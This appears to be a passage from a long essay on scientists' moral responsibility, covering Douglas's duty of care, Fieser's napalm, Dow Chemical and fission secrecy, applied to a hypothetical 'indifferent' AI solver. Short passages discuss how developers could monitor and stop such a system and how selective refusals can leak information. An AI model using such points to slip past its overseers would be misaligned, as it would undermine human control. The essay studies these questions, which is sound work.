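In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) rejects Bridgman's conclusion by appealing to duties that everyone has, without giving scientists any special duty towards society. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence as creating such a risk unknowingly when one should have known.

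Her example is a landowner who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. A landowner who never thinks about how to control the fire is negligent if it spreads to the neighbours' land, and one who knows it may spread but lights it anyway is reckless. The landowner doesn't want the neighbours' land to burn in either case, but is responsible for the damage in both. Some risks are justified, such as speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital, so the duty is to weigh risks rather than avoid them all.

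Some jobs release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime need not report it, although most other people who learned of it should. Douglas argues that this works only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. Bridgman's scientist would need a similar system, and Douglas thinks none exists.

She also doesn't accept that knowledge is valuable enough to override everything else. If it were, parents would hand over their children for chemical experiments, since controlled tests on people might be the only way to understand fully what a substance does to the body. In a later book, which Jalloh discusses, she rejected a more modest version of Bridgman's argument, the claim that worrying about consequences would hamper scientists so much that society would lose more than it gained. One of her reasons was that scientists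 have sometimes had to consider consequences to do their work at all. Before the first atomic test, for instance, Bethe checked that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Only someone working on the project was likely to have thought of that danger. Researchers also make many choices that never appear in the published report, such as how to adjust a method or interpret an ambiguous measurement. Douglas argues that other people could take over the duty of care only if they followed the research at every stage and had the power to change the scientists' decisions. Such close oversight would destroy scientists' autonomy, so they must either carry the responsibility themselves or give up much of the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect.

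She thinks most research should continue, though scientists may have to work more slowly, as a careful driver takes longer to arrive. She expects them to foresee what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, not to have perfect foresight. She thinks this standard is easier to establish for scientists than for most people because they constantly discuss the implications of one another's work. The test is useful when a harmful application is already in view, but if nobody could have imagined the application for another thirty years, the scientist was not negligent and the duty of care offers no protection. Official attitudes have since moved in her direction. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, reports that recent statements of scientists' duties treat social responsibility as part of research freedom, whereas earlier ones set the two against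 each other.

Her dilemma is less severe when the researcher is an AI. An indifferent solver does not mind losing its autonomy, so its developers could record every step of its work and stop it at any point. This would take time and staff. The developers would also need to understand the work well enough to recognise a dangerous step, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than they are.

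The duty of care would remain with those people. A developer that never tried to find out what its system's answers could do would be negligent. If the system's forecast showed an unreasonable risk and the developer released the answer anyway, the developer would be reckless.

### A more sympathetic reading

Jalloh thinks critics have misunderstood what Bridgman was defending. On his reading, Bridgman's main claim concerns which values can justify a scientific judgement, and he illustrates it with chess. A player may choose a weaker move to teach a beginner, which may be kind but does not make it a better chess move. Similarly, the good that would follow if a hypothesis were true does not strengthen the evidence for it.

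The scientist may still turn down a project, campaign for arms control or work for the government. Bridgman objected to society imposing such responsibilities on people for being scientists. This makes his life easier to reconcile with his argument. He could volunteer to help build a weapon and later sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which warned of the danger of hydrogen bombs, without giving up the principle that neither decision was part of science itself. Jalloh admits that the individualist philosophy behind this view is unlikely to win many supporters today.

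Like Jeffrey's defence of scientists who only report probabilities, this reading supports reporting results honestly but does not help anyone decide whether to start a project or publish its results. A 1952 article in Physics Today pointed out that scientists make choices even though science itself does not. Someone who sets fire to a field to study fire still has obligations to the neighbours.

Bridgman's two roles also differ from the two parts of an AI system because one person held both. When Bridgman learned something dangerous as a scientist, he could act on it as a citizen the same day. An indifferent solver has only the scientist's role. Someone else has to take the citizen's role, and that person may not know what the solver has found.

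### What society's controls would have to do

Bridgman's argument therefore depends on whether other people can control how results are applied. The defence lawyer's position shows roughly what this requires. The police and prosecutors are in place before a crime happens, have legal powers to investigate it, and do not work for the defendant. If the police learned of crimes only years later, or if the defendant employed the prosecutor, the lawyer's silence would be much harder to justify.

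The arrangement can fail because of timing alone. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example announces that a magnet opens a common door lock, and leaves the problem to manufacturers and regulators. If they need two years to replace the locks, and a thief needs a week to buy a magnet and practise, the thief has 103 weeks to break in before the locks are replaced.

Legislators and the public also cannot regulate a weapon that is kept secret from them. If a government ordered the weapon, the body that Bridgman expected to restrain its use is also the customer. Both problems arose with napalm, which one of Bridgman's Harvard colleagues was developing while Bridgman did his own war work.

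### Fieser and napalm

In late 1940, a year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government asked the organic chemist Louis Fieser and other young professors to work in secret on weapons. James Conant, Harvard's president, helped to organise the group. According to Lemann's *Napalm's Daddy 31 Years Later*, based on an interview with Fieser for The Harvard Crimson, Fieser was about to begin on explosives when a reorganisation moved him to poison gas. He disliked the idea but accepted it. While he waited for new safety equipment, he became interested in incendiaries, weapons designed to start fires. The United States had only one, which was widely thought ineffective, and his superiors agreed to let him look for something better.

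The government thus had the technical problem of finding a material that would set buildings alight more reliably. Fieser judged each candidate by how much of a wooden frame it burned away, and this measure did not include effects on people. His group's early versions depended on a raw material from Malaya, and the Japanese invasion in December 1941 cut off the supply. By early January 1942 the group had a substitute, which he named napalm. In his tests it was seven times as effective as the existing weapon.

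American forces began using napalm in mid-1942, and by the end of the war they were using 75 million pounds (about 34,000 tonnes) a year. They used it in bombs against cities and in flamethrowers against Japanese soldiers in caves. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed tens of thousands of people. In *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) call an incendiary raid on Tokyo perhaps the deadliest single night in the history of warfare.

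Fieser went back to teaching after the war and never worked for the government again. In his 1964 memoir, he described the research with pride. When the use of napalm in Vietnam became controversial a few years later, he told reporters that inventing it gave him no right to judge its morality. He changed his position somewhat in June 1972, after reading in a Boston newspaper that a napalm accident in Vietnam had killed or maimed 20 civilians and soldiers. A week later he wrote to President Nixon suggesting an international agreement to outlaw napalm. Nixon's science adviser replied that napalm's uses were "difficult to predict or control" and promised to consider the suggestion carefully. Fieser told Lemann that he had got "the brush-off".

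Fieser still did not regret the invention, and he did not oppose professors working on weapons in wartime. He said he had discovered that one kind of fuel burned more efficiently than another and did not see why he should be ashamed of it. He asked, "Why should the investigator be called on to rule on the uses?"

### What Fieser could have known

Fieser also said that his group had never thought of using napalm on people but had been thinking of "wooden structures, factories". Contakes and Jashinsky compare this claim with what he knew at the time, and the comparison makes it doubtful.

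When Fieser began working on fire bombs in 1941, he had some excuse for not expecting them to be used on civilians. The United States was not at war for most of that year, its air force was committed to precision bombing of military targets, and American and British leaders had condemned German attacks on civilians. But Germany had already dropped incendiaries on Warsaw and on residential parts of London, and Britain had been bombing German cities since the end of 1940, so he also had reason to wonder whether his own side would do the same. In July 1943 a British raid on Hamburg, using a different incendiary from Fieser's, started a firestorm that killed more than 40,000 people.

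The strongest evidence comes from trials at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The army built model villages there to resemble German and Japanese working-class housing, then bombed them, rebuilt them and bombed them again to find the best way of burning such districts down. Nobody lived in the model houses, so the results could be recorded as damage to roofs and timber, with no casualties. But anyone, chemist or not, could see that real houses would have people in them.

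Contakes and Jashinsky add that even if Fieser somehow did not know what the Utah trials were for, he was a driving force behind a project to release bats carrying small incendiary bombs over Japanese cities. In Lemann's account of the 1973 interview, the bats were to nest in "enemy installations", but Fieser's own memoir shows that the researchers had German and Japanese houses in mind from the beginning.

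Contakes and Jashinsky imagine a range of projects, from burning diseased livestock to attacking bunkers with flamethrowers to destroying whole cities. They conclude that Fieser's work moved along this range during the war. He first failed to consider foreseeable uses against civilians, and later promoted them. In Douglas's terms, he was negligent at first. His later conduct was arguably worse than reckless, because burning homes had become the purpose of the bat project rather than a side effect.

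His plea is more convincing about Vietnam. Contakes and Jashinsky accept that he probably could not have foreseen indiscriminate use in later wars. But by the end of the Second World War he knew that napalm burned soldiers as well as buildings, so his surprise in 1972 is hard to understand.

Ignorance can also stop being an excuse once a person learns how their work is used. Contakes and Jashinsky cite Bruno Tesch, who helped to develop the pesticide Zyklon B long before the Nazis used it in gas chambers. Nobody blames him for that early work. But he later ran a company that supplied the pesticide to the death camps, and he kept supplying it after he learned what it was for. A tribunal sentenced him to death after the war. Fieser's conduct was very different, but we can also ask whether he was responsible for what he did after he understood what the bombs would do.

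### Dow Chemical

Dow Chemical made napalm for the American military during the Vietnam War. Protesters told the company that American forces were using it indiscriminately on civilians, so Dow could not claim ignorance of how its product might be used. According to Contakes and Jashinsky, Dow weighed this accusation against what it saw as an obligation to support the government and its soldiers. It was unclear at the time whether the accusation was true.

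Uncertainty is a weaker excuse than ignorance, because a company facing a serious and specific accusation has reason to investigate it, while someone who has never heard of a danger may have no reason to look for it. Dow's main defence was therefore that an elected government, fighting a war it considered just, had asked for the product. This has some force, because a democracy could hardly function if every supplier conducted its own foreign policy. But the defence fails if the government is doing what the protesters accuse it of.

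Dow could also stop contributing at any time, because each delivery was a new contribution. Fieser could not withdraw his results once he had handed them over, and thirty years later he could only write a letter. An AI developer can be in either position. If it runs the system as a service, it can cut off a customer tomorrow, as Dow could. If it publishes the model's weights, it is in Fieser's position and can only appeal to the people who now have them.

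Dow also had limited power over the supply of napalm. The company stopped making it for the military in 1969, when another firm won the contract, and the supply continued.

### The checks that came later

By the time Lemann interviewed Fieser, Harvard had banned classified government research. Under that rule, Fieser could not have done secret work in its laboratories, and colleagues or students could have read about his experiments and objected. Lemann thought it unlikely that anyone would develop weapons at Harvard soon. The ban gave Harvard a way to refuse such work, but it did little to control the weapon because the government could still pay for the same research in its own laboratories or in private companies.

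A 1980 protocol to the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons, adopted three years after Fieser's death, restricts the use of incendiary weapons. It prohibits attacking civilians with them and dropping them from aircraft on a military target that lies within a concentration of civilians. A raid like the one on Tokyo would violate it. But countries may still make and keep incendiaries and use them on soldiers away from civilians, so the protocol is much weaker than the ban Fieser proposed to Nixon.

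The protocol also binds only the countries that accept it. American forces dropped firebombs similar to napalm in Iraq in 2003. The United States joined the protocol in 2009, but reserved the right to use incendiaries on targets among civilians if it judged that they would do less harm than other weapons.

Society therefore took on some of the work that Bridgman had assigned to it, but slowly. Bombers burned Tokyo in the fourth year after napalm was invented. Countries agreed on a partial rule 38 years after the invention, and the country that invented napalm took another 29 years to accept the rule.

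### Which excuses an indifferent solver could inherit

Bridgman left the control of applications to others, Fieser said he had not known, and Dow pointed to a legitimate client. People who do this kind of work often add that someone else would have done it anyway. An indifferent solver would offer none of these excuses because it has no wish to escape blame. Its developers might, and some of the excuses would be better than others.

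Ignorance is a weaker excuse for Scientist AI than for the others, because the estimator's purpose is to predict what will happen, and unlike Fieser it would have no motive to avoid thinking about who lived in the houses. A solver that worked only on abstract mathematics might know nothing about the effects of its results, but its developers would know something about them. Even if they had never seen a particular question, that would not excuse them if they had known that some of the millions of questions would be dangerous, just as the landowner is not excused by not knowing which neighbour's barn would burn.

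Even a system that forecasts harm can repeat Fieser's mistake if its designers define harm too narrowly. If they told it to forecast only damage to buildings, it could predict the destruction from the Tokyo raid accurately without mentioning the people killed.

The claim that someone else would have done it is often at least partly true. Other chemists in the United States and Britain were working on incendiaries at the same time as Fieser, and Hamburg was burned without napalm. If a rival group had reached the same result six months later, the military would still have had more than two and a half years to prepare for the Tokyo raid. Fieser's work therefore probably made much less difference than one would assume from the number of deaths.

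The mathematician Jacob Bronowski was sceptical about refusal for a related reason. Bronowski (1956), in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, argued that a mass strike of scientists against war research would not work, because too many of them were fallible. Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose five groups could develop a weapon, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is

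0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If one group decides to refuse whatever happens, the chance that nobody builds the weapon rises by eight percentage points, to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Its refusal will probably not prevent the weapon. Refusing together has more effect. Barbour, in *Applied Science And Human Welfare*, mentions eighteen leading German physicists, four of them Nobel laureates, who declared in 1957 that they would not work on anything connected with nuclear weapons. A government that wanted such weapons would have had to build them without any of the eighteen.

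For an AI, the strength of this excuse depends on how far ahead the system is. Refusing changes little if a freely available model can give the same answer, but if no other system or person could find it for another year, the excuse is false for that year. A developer's decision also covers every copy of its system, so deciding to refuse can have the same effect as thousands of scientists refusing together.

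A solver that answers the public cannot claim to be serving a legitimate client, because it often has no way of knowing who is asking. Restricting access to approved users would let it make that claim, but the excuse is weak because legitimate clients can also do harm. Fieser's client was an elected government at war with Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, about as legitimate a client as a weapons researcher could have, and it used his work to burn Tokyo. An approved user may also give a solver work that would trouble a person but not the solver. Fieser felt some reluctance about working on poison gas, although he took the assignment.

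The division-of-labour excuse applies fully to an indifferent solver, because the solver is designed to do the research and leave the consequences to others. Whether this is acceptable depends entirely on those others. In Scientist AI, the scaffold and the people who set its threshold do part of that job before an answer gets out, which is earlier than anyone restrained the use of napalm. After that, the solver depends on the same laws and officials as Bridgman did, and they would have to keep up with a researcher that can produce in an afternoon what took Fieser's group months. If the approved user is a government, the officials may also have to restrain their own employer, as in 1945.

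## Nuclear fission: physicists who tried to keep a discovery secret

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, particles that enter an atomic nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. They expected to make elements heavier than uranium but, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, they found lighter ones, including barium. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process that releases a great deal of energy, though none of the four had been looking for a weapon.

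Bridgman later argued that controlling how such discoveries were used was a job for politicians and officials. Some physicists tried to do it themselves, first by keeping results out of print and then by arguing about how the United States should use the bomb.

### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If the split releases more neutrons, those can split other nuclei, and so on. Whether this chain reaction grows or dies out depends on

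k = ν × f

Here ν is the average number of neutrons each fission releases, and f is the fraction of them that cause another fission. If k is 0.9, one fission leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and the total is only ten fissions. If k is 2, the number doubles each time. After 80 doublings the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

In January 1939 nobody knew ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission. To keep a chain reaction going, half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission if ν was 2, but only 29% if it was 3.5. A physicist who learned the number would still be a long way from building a bomb, but would know whether to take the possibility seriously.

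### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard then had in mind. Some suspected that he was after money. Szilard eventually gave up on the idea and wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent, just as Hahn and Strassmann were discovering fission.

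Szilard heard about fission in January, in the United States, and wanted to keep any evidence that it released neutrons from the Germans. He most needed to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague I. I. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

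Rabi did not dispute the estimate but argued that the stakes mattered too, as Rudner later did about drugs and belt buckles. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi did this by playing down an unlikely danger, while he did it by assuming the danger was real and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was the most likely to look for the neutrons. He said that physicists in New York were considering secrecy and that he would cable if they agreed on it. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that it had found neutrons.

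Szilard had meanwhile borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's team found them in a separate experiment. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted the majority's decision and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

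When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was no longer anything to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them in withholding results, because the Americans could read his work but he couldn't read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

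While Pegram considered the plan, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled it to Hans Halban, a friend in the Paris group. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying fission. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret, but he agreed to help.

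### Why one refusal was enough

In his final reply, on 7 April, Joliot-Curie said he wanted to "publish now". Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. If someone else published first, they might lose credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected manuscripts to leak to Germany.

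The French physicists' doubts had grown when an American press report announced that the Washington group had already seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, a harmless by-product, but the French took the report as a sign that the important facts were getting out. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official history, attributes their refusal to a different publication, a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

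On 22 April, *Nature* printed their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson warned his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Harteck later explained that scientific research had no support in those days, so the danger that alarmed Szilard also gave a German scientist a way to get funding.

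Pegram let the Columbia papers go to print, partly because of a mistake, according to Szilard. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

Each scientist who refuses to build a weapon can delay it a little. Secrecy is more fragile, because once one group publishes, the others lose credit by waiting, without protecting the secret. So each group's willingness to keep quiet depends on how much it trusts all the others. The French had little reason to trust people they had barely heard from.

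Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, so an agreement between them might have held, though probably for months rather than years, since other physicists could also obtain radium. The general idea was already public. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that physicists mostly regarded it as a matter for the next generation.

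### The Breit committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard held back his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and he suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications. But the federal committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

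Two papers that spring showed why it was unwise to let each author decide whether to publish. Louis Turner, of Princeton, predicted that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Weart writes that Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Turner asked Szilard about the paper before publishing it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay it. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had observed the first step of the same process but did not connect it with fission. They published in June, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

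Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed prepublication review through the National Research Council. The official history in Atomic Archive describes the procedure:

1. A journal's editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the main committee.
2. Breit usually circulated it among the members of his uranium subcommittee.
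3. They considered whether the journal should publish it.
4. Breit told the editor the result.

The scheme was voluntary. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating within a year.

In the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit said that some colleagues had been sceptical, including Lee DuBridge, who later admitted that Breit had been right. Breit left the word uranium out of his subcommittee's name to avoid drawing attention to it. Szilard had campaigned longest for such a committee, but Breit left him off it because some people were prejudiced against him.

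In 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, prepared 18 withheld letters and articles for publication. They included two papers from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of their authors, McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so they still received credit despite the delay.

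Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he worked through editors. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, and an editor had no discovery of his own to protect. Breit also started while Germany was defeating France, which made the danger easy to believe. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Reviewers of bird flu papers seventy years later had neither advantage.

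It is harder to judge how much the committee slowed other countries. The committee kept the plutonium papers from foreign readers, but nearly a hundred articles on fission had appeared by the autumn of 1939, before it existed. The French, British and German programmes had also begun, so the committee could only delay particular steps.

### Did a secret about graphite mislead Germany?

The strongest case for secrecy is a measurement made at Columbia. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. The main candidates were carbon (as graphite) and heavy water, which was scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's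 side and the figure stayed secret.

The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured a much higher figure in Germany, and the German programme turned to heavy water. It never obtained enough. Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make this much less likely. Physicists express absorption as the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, here in millibarns. The figures for pure carbon were:

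| Source of the figure | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's prediction for the German programme, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat measurement, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern simulation | 3.15 |

The secret figure was thus the same as the one Heisenberg had already given the German army. Park and colleagues think Anderson and Fermi got so close to the modern value by accident, because errors in their method made the absorption look too low.

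Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He burned a sample and measured the impurities in the ash, but some of the boron had escaped during burning, so he attributed the absorption it caused to the carbon. Fermi had the same problem that month. Within a few months, Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found the boron in the German graphite, and the army knew of his finding when it ruled out carbon in February 1942. Its report concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

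The Americans had better raw material for graphite. In the winter of 1941–42 they found exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the government gave the reactor's graphite the highest wartime priority. Germany's main graphite producer had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940, months before Fermi's measurement, and German steelmakers were short of all kinds of coke.

*Walther Bothe's Graphite* (Reed, 2020) also treats Bothe's figure as mistaken, so the dispute is about how much the mistake mattered. Publication might have made the Germans suspect impurities sooner, but it would not have given them clean coke. The secret may have mattered more outside Germany. British and Soviet scientists also neglected carbon at first, and in Washington the low figure helped Szilard's allies argue for more money.

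### Silence as a signal

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

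Flerov was well placed to notice because in 1940 he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and American physicists had not responded. Igor Golovin, who worked in the Soviet programme, later said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that there was an American bomb project, in a remark quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. Soviet intelligence also reported on Western work, and the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943. TIME reported the censorship itself and added that the *Physical Review* now came out only once a month.

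Withholding the papers still protected their details. Flerov could infer that there was a project, but not how to make plutonium. A gap in the literature reveals the most when it is sudden and covers one subject. Similarly, if Scientist AI refuses only some requests, a refusal can confirm that a recipe works.

German physicists seem to have drawn a different conclusion. When news of Hiroshima reached a group of them in British custody, Heisenberg suggested that somebody in America was bluffing, and Hahn said that if the Americans had a bomb, they had been "very clever in keeping it secret". But *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) warns against reading too much into the conversation. Members of the German programme shared knowledge so poorly that one member's surprise does not show what the others knew.

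### Leaving the project

In 1942 the American army took charge of the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 evidence from Europe showed that it would not.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left in December 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he described his shock that March when the project's director, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. He later said he resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up their own bomb project.

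Rotblat may also have left for other reasons. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that the British eased him out because a dispute with Groves over French scientists had made it convenient to remove anyone who was not a British citizen. Rotblat's family was also trapped in Poland. His objections to nuclear weapons were sincere, since he spent decades campaigning against them, but his departure is less certain evidence of what conscience alone can do.

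It did not slow work on the bomb. CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue. Weisskopf, who had helped Szilard in 1939 because he feared the Nazis, was among those who stayed. In a memoir quoted in Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011), he recalled that his misgivings faded as the daily work absorbed him. Looking back, he was disappointed that he had not thought of quitting after Germany's defeat.

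### The Franck Report and the petition

Objections to using the bomb came mainly from the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945 seven scientists there, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard and Seaborg, completed a report. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place instead of using it on Japan without warning. They also warned that the first use could mean "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

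Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, added a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson may never have read the report. His advisers on the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

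The committee also had its own Scientific Panel, which consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence. In their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June 1945, they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in solving the political and military problems of atomic power. Five days later the committee confirmed its recommendation.

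Szilard had already appealed to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, without success. In July he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves kept it until 1 August. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July, while Truman was at a conference in Germany, and he probably never saw the petition.

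Poor delivery was only part of the problem. Stimson could read the opposite advice from four scientists at least as eminent as Franck's Chicago group. The group also had nothing to withhold, because the government already owned the bombs.

### Oppenheimer's explanation

In November 1945 Oppenheimer spoke to the scientists at Los Alamos about why they had built the bomb. He mentioned motives such as fear of Germany and curiosity, but called the work "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist," he told them, "you cannot stop such a thing."

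In 1954 Oppenheimer gave a less lofty account at the hearing that ended his access to government secrets. Officials asked why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after a better design appeared. He replied that when you see something that is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success". He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

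This was an accurate description of most people at Los Alamos, and Weisskopf's memoir supports it. But it was wrong as a claim about what scientists must do. Rotblat did stop working on the bomb, for whatever mix of reasons, and Szilard had argued about consequences before anyone had measured a neutron from fission.

### When scientists had influence

In March 1939 a physicist with $2,000 of borrowed money could produce a crucial result and help decide who would see it. In February 1940 the government made its first payment for materials, which was only $6,000. By November 1941 it had approved 16 projects worth about $300,000. The first reactor, built in 1942, needed about 250 tons of graphite, which the scientists could get only because the government took over a manufacturer's production.

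As the work moved from laboratories to factories, physicists lost control of it to the people who supplied the money and materials. The evidence of danger grew over the same period, so the physicists had the most control when the evidence was weakest. Fermi's estimate of a 10% chance of a chain reaction was a poor basis for asking Joliot-Curie not to publish a discovery. By 1945 it was clear that a bomb was possible, but the Chicago scientists could only write to officials.

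The months after June 1940 were an exception because physicists could see the danger clearly by then and could still decide what to publish. Breit's committee lost most of its work as the physicists whose papers it reviewed joined secret war projects, where the government controlled their results.

### An indifferent solver in their place

If physicists in 1939 had been able to ask an indifferent solver how many neutrons a fission releases, it would have told anyone who asked, whether in New York, Paris or Berlin. Unlike Szilard, it would not have proposed secrecy. It also would not have shared Joliot-Curie's reasons for refusing secrecy, because it would not have wanted credit or funding, or held open science as a principle. If its operators had told it to withhold the number, it would have done so without objecting.

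The operators would still have faced a problem like the one in Paris, because every company running such a system would have to keep any agreement to withhold the answer. A company has at least as much to lose by keeping quiet as a laboratory had.

An accurate solver could have replaced Fermi's 10% estimate with near certainty months before the experiments did. That might have persuaded him to support secrecy, but the same answer would have been just as useful to Harteck. In 1940, Breit's reviewers could have learned from the solver that McMillan and Abelson's paper pointed towards plutonium, an implication the two had missed, but only if someone had thought to ask. The same explanation would have helped a German physicist far more than the paper did.

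At Los Alamos, the solver would have had no reason to stop when news came that Germany had no bomb. Nearly all the human scientists continued too, so the solver's continuing would have made little difference to the date of the first test. In June 1945 it could have estimated the chance that a demonstration would lead Japan to surrender, which the Scientific Panel had to judge with little evidence. Stimson would still have had to ask for that estimate and decide how many lives to risk on it.

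A larger difference would have come after the war. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of people, and some of them understood the bomb before the public knew it existed. According to Bridger, scientists failed to prevent the bomb's use but had some success in campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. If a solver had done the physics for a few officials, far fewer people would have known enough to start that campaign.

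## Number theory and secret codes, 1940 to 1982

By the end of the 1970s, the American government was trying to restrict research that depended on number theory, the study of whole numbers and especially of primes, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The physicists who studied fission in 1939 had suspected early on that it might lead to a weapon, but mathematicians seemed to have much less reason to worry. G. H. Hardy of Cambridge, who worked largely on number theory, wrote in his 1940 essay *A Mathematician's Apology* that "Real mathematics has no effects on war."

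### Hardy's claim

Hardy used "real" mathematics to mean work of lasting beauty, such as that of Fermat, Euler and Gauss. He counted relativity and quantum mechanics as real too. He called most of what schools teach and engineers use "trivial". Ballistics and aerodynamics had military uses, but he found them "repulsively ugly and intolerably dull" and would not call them real.

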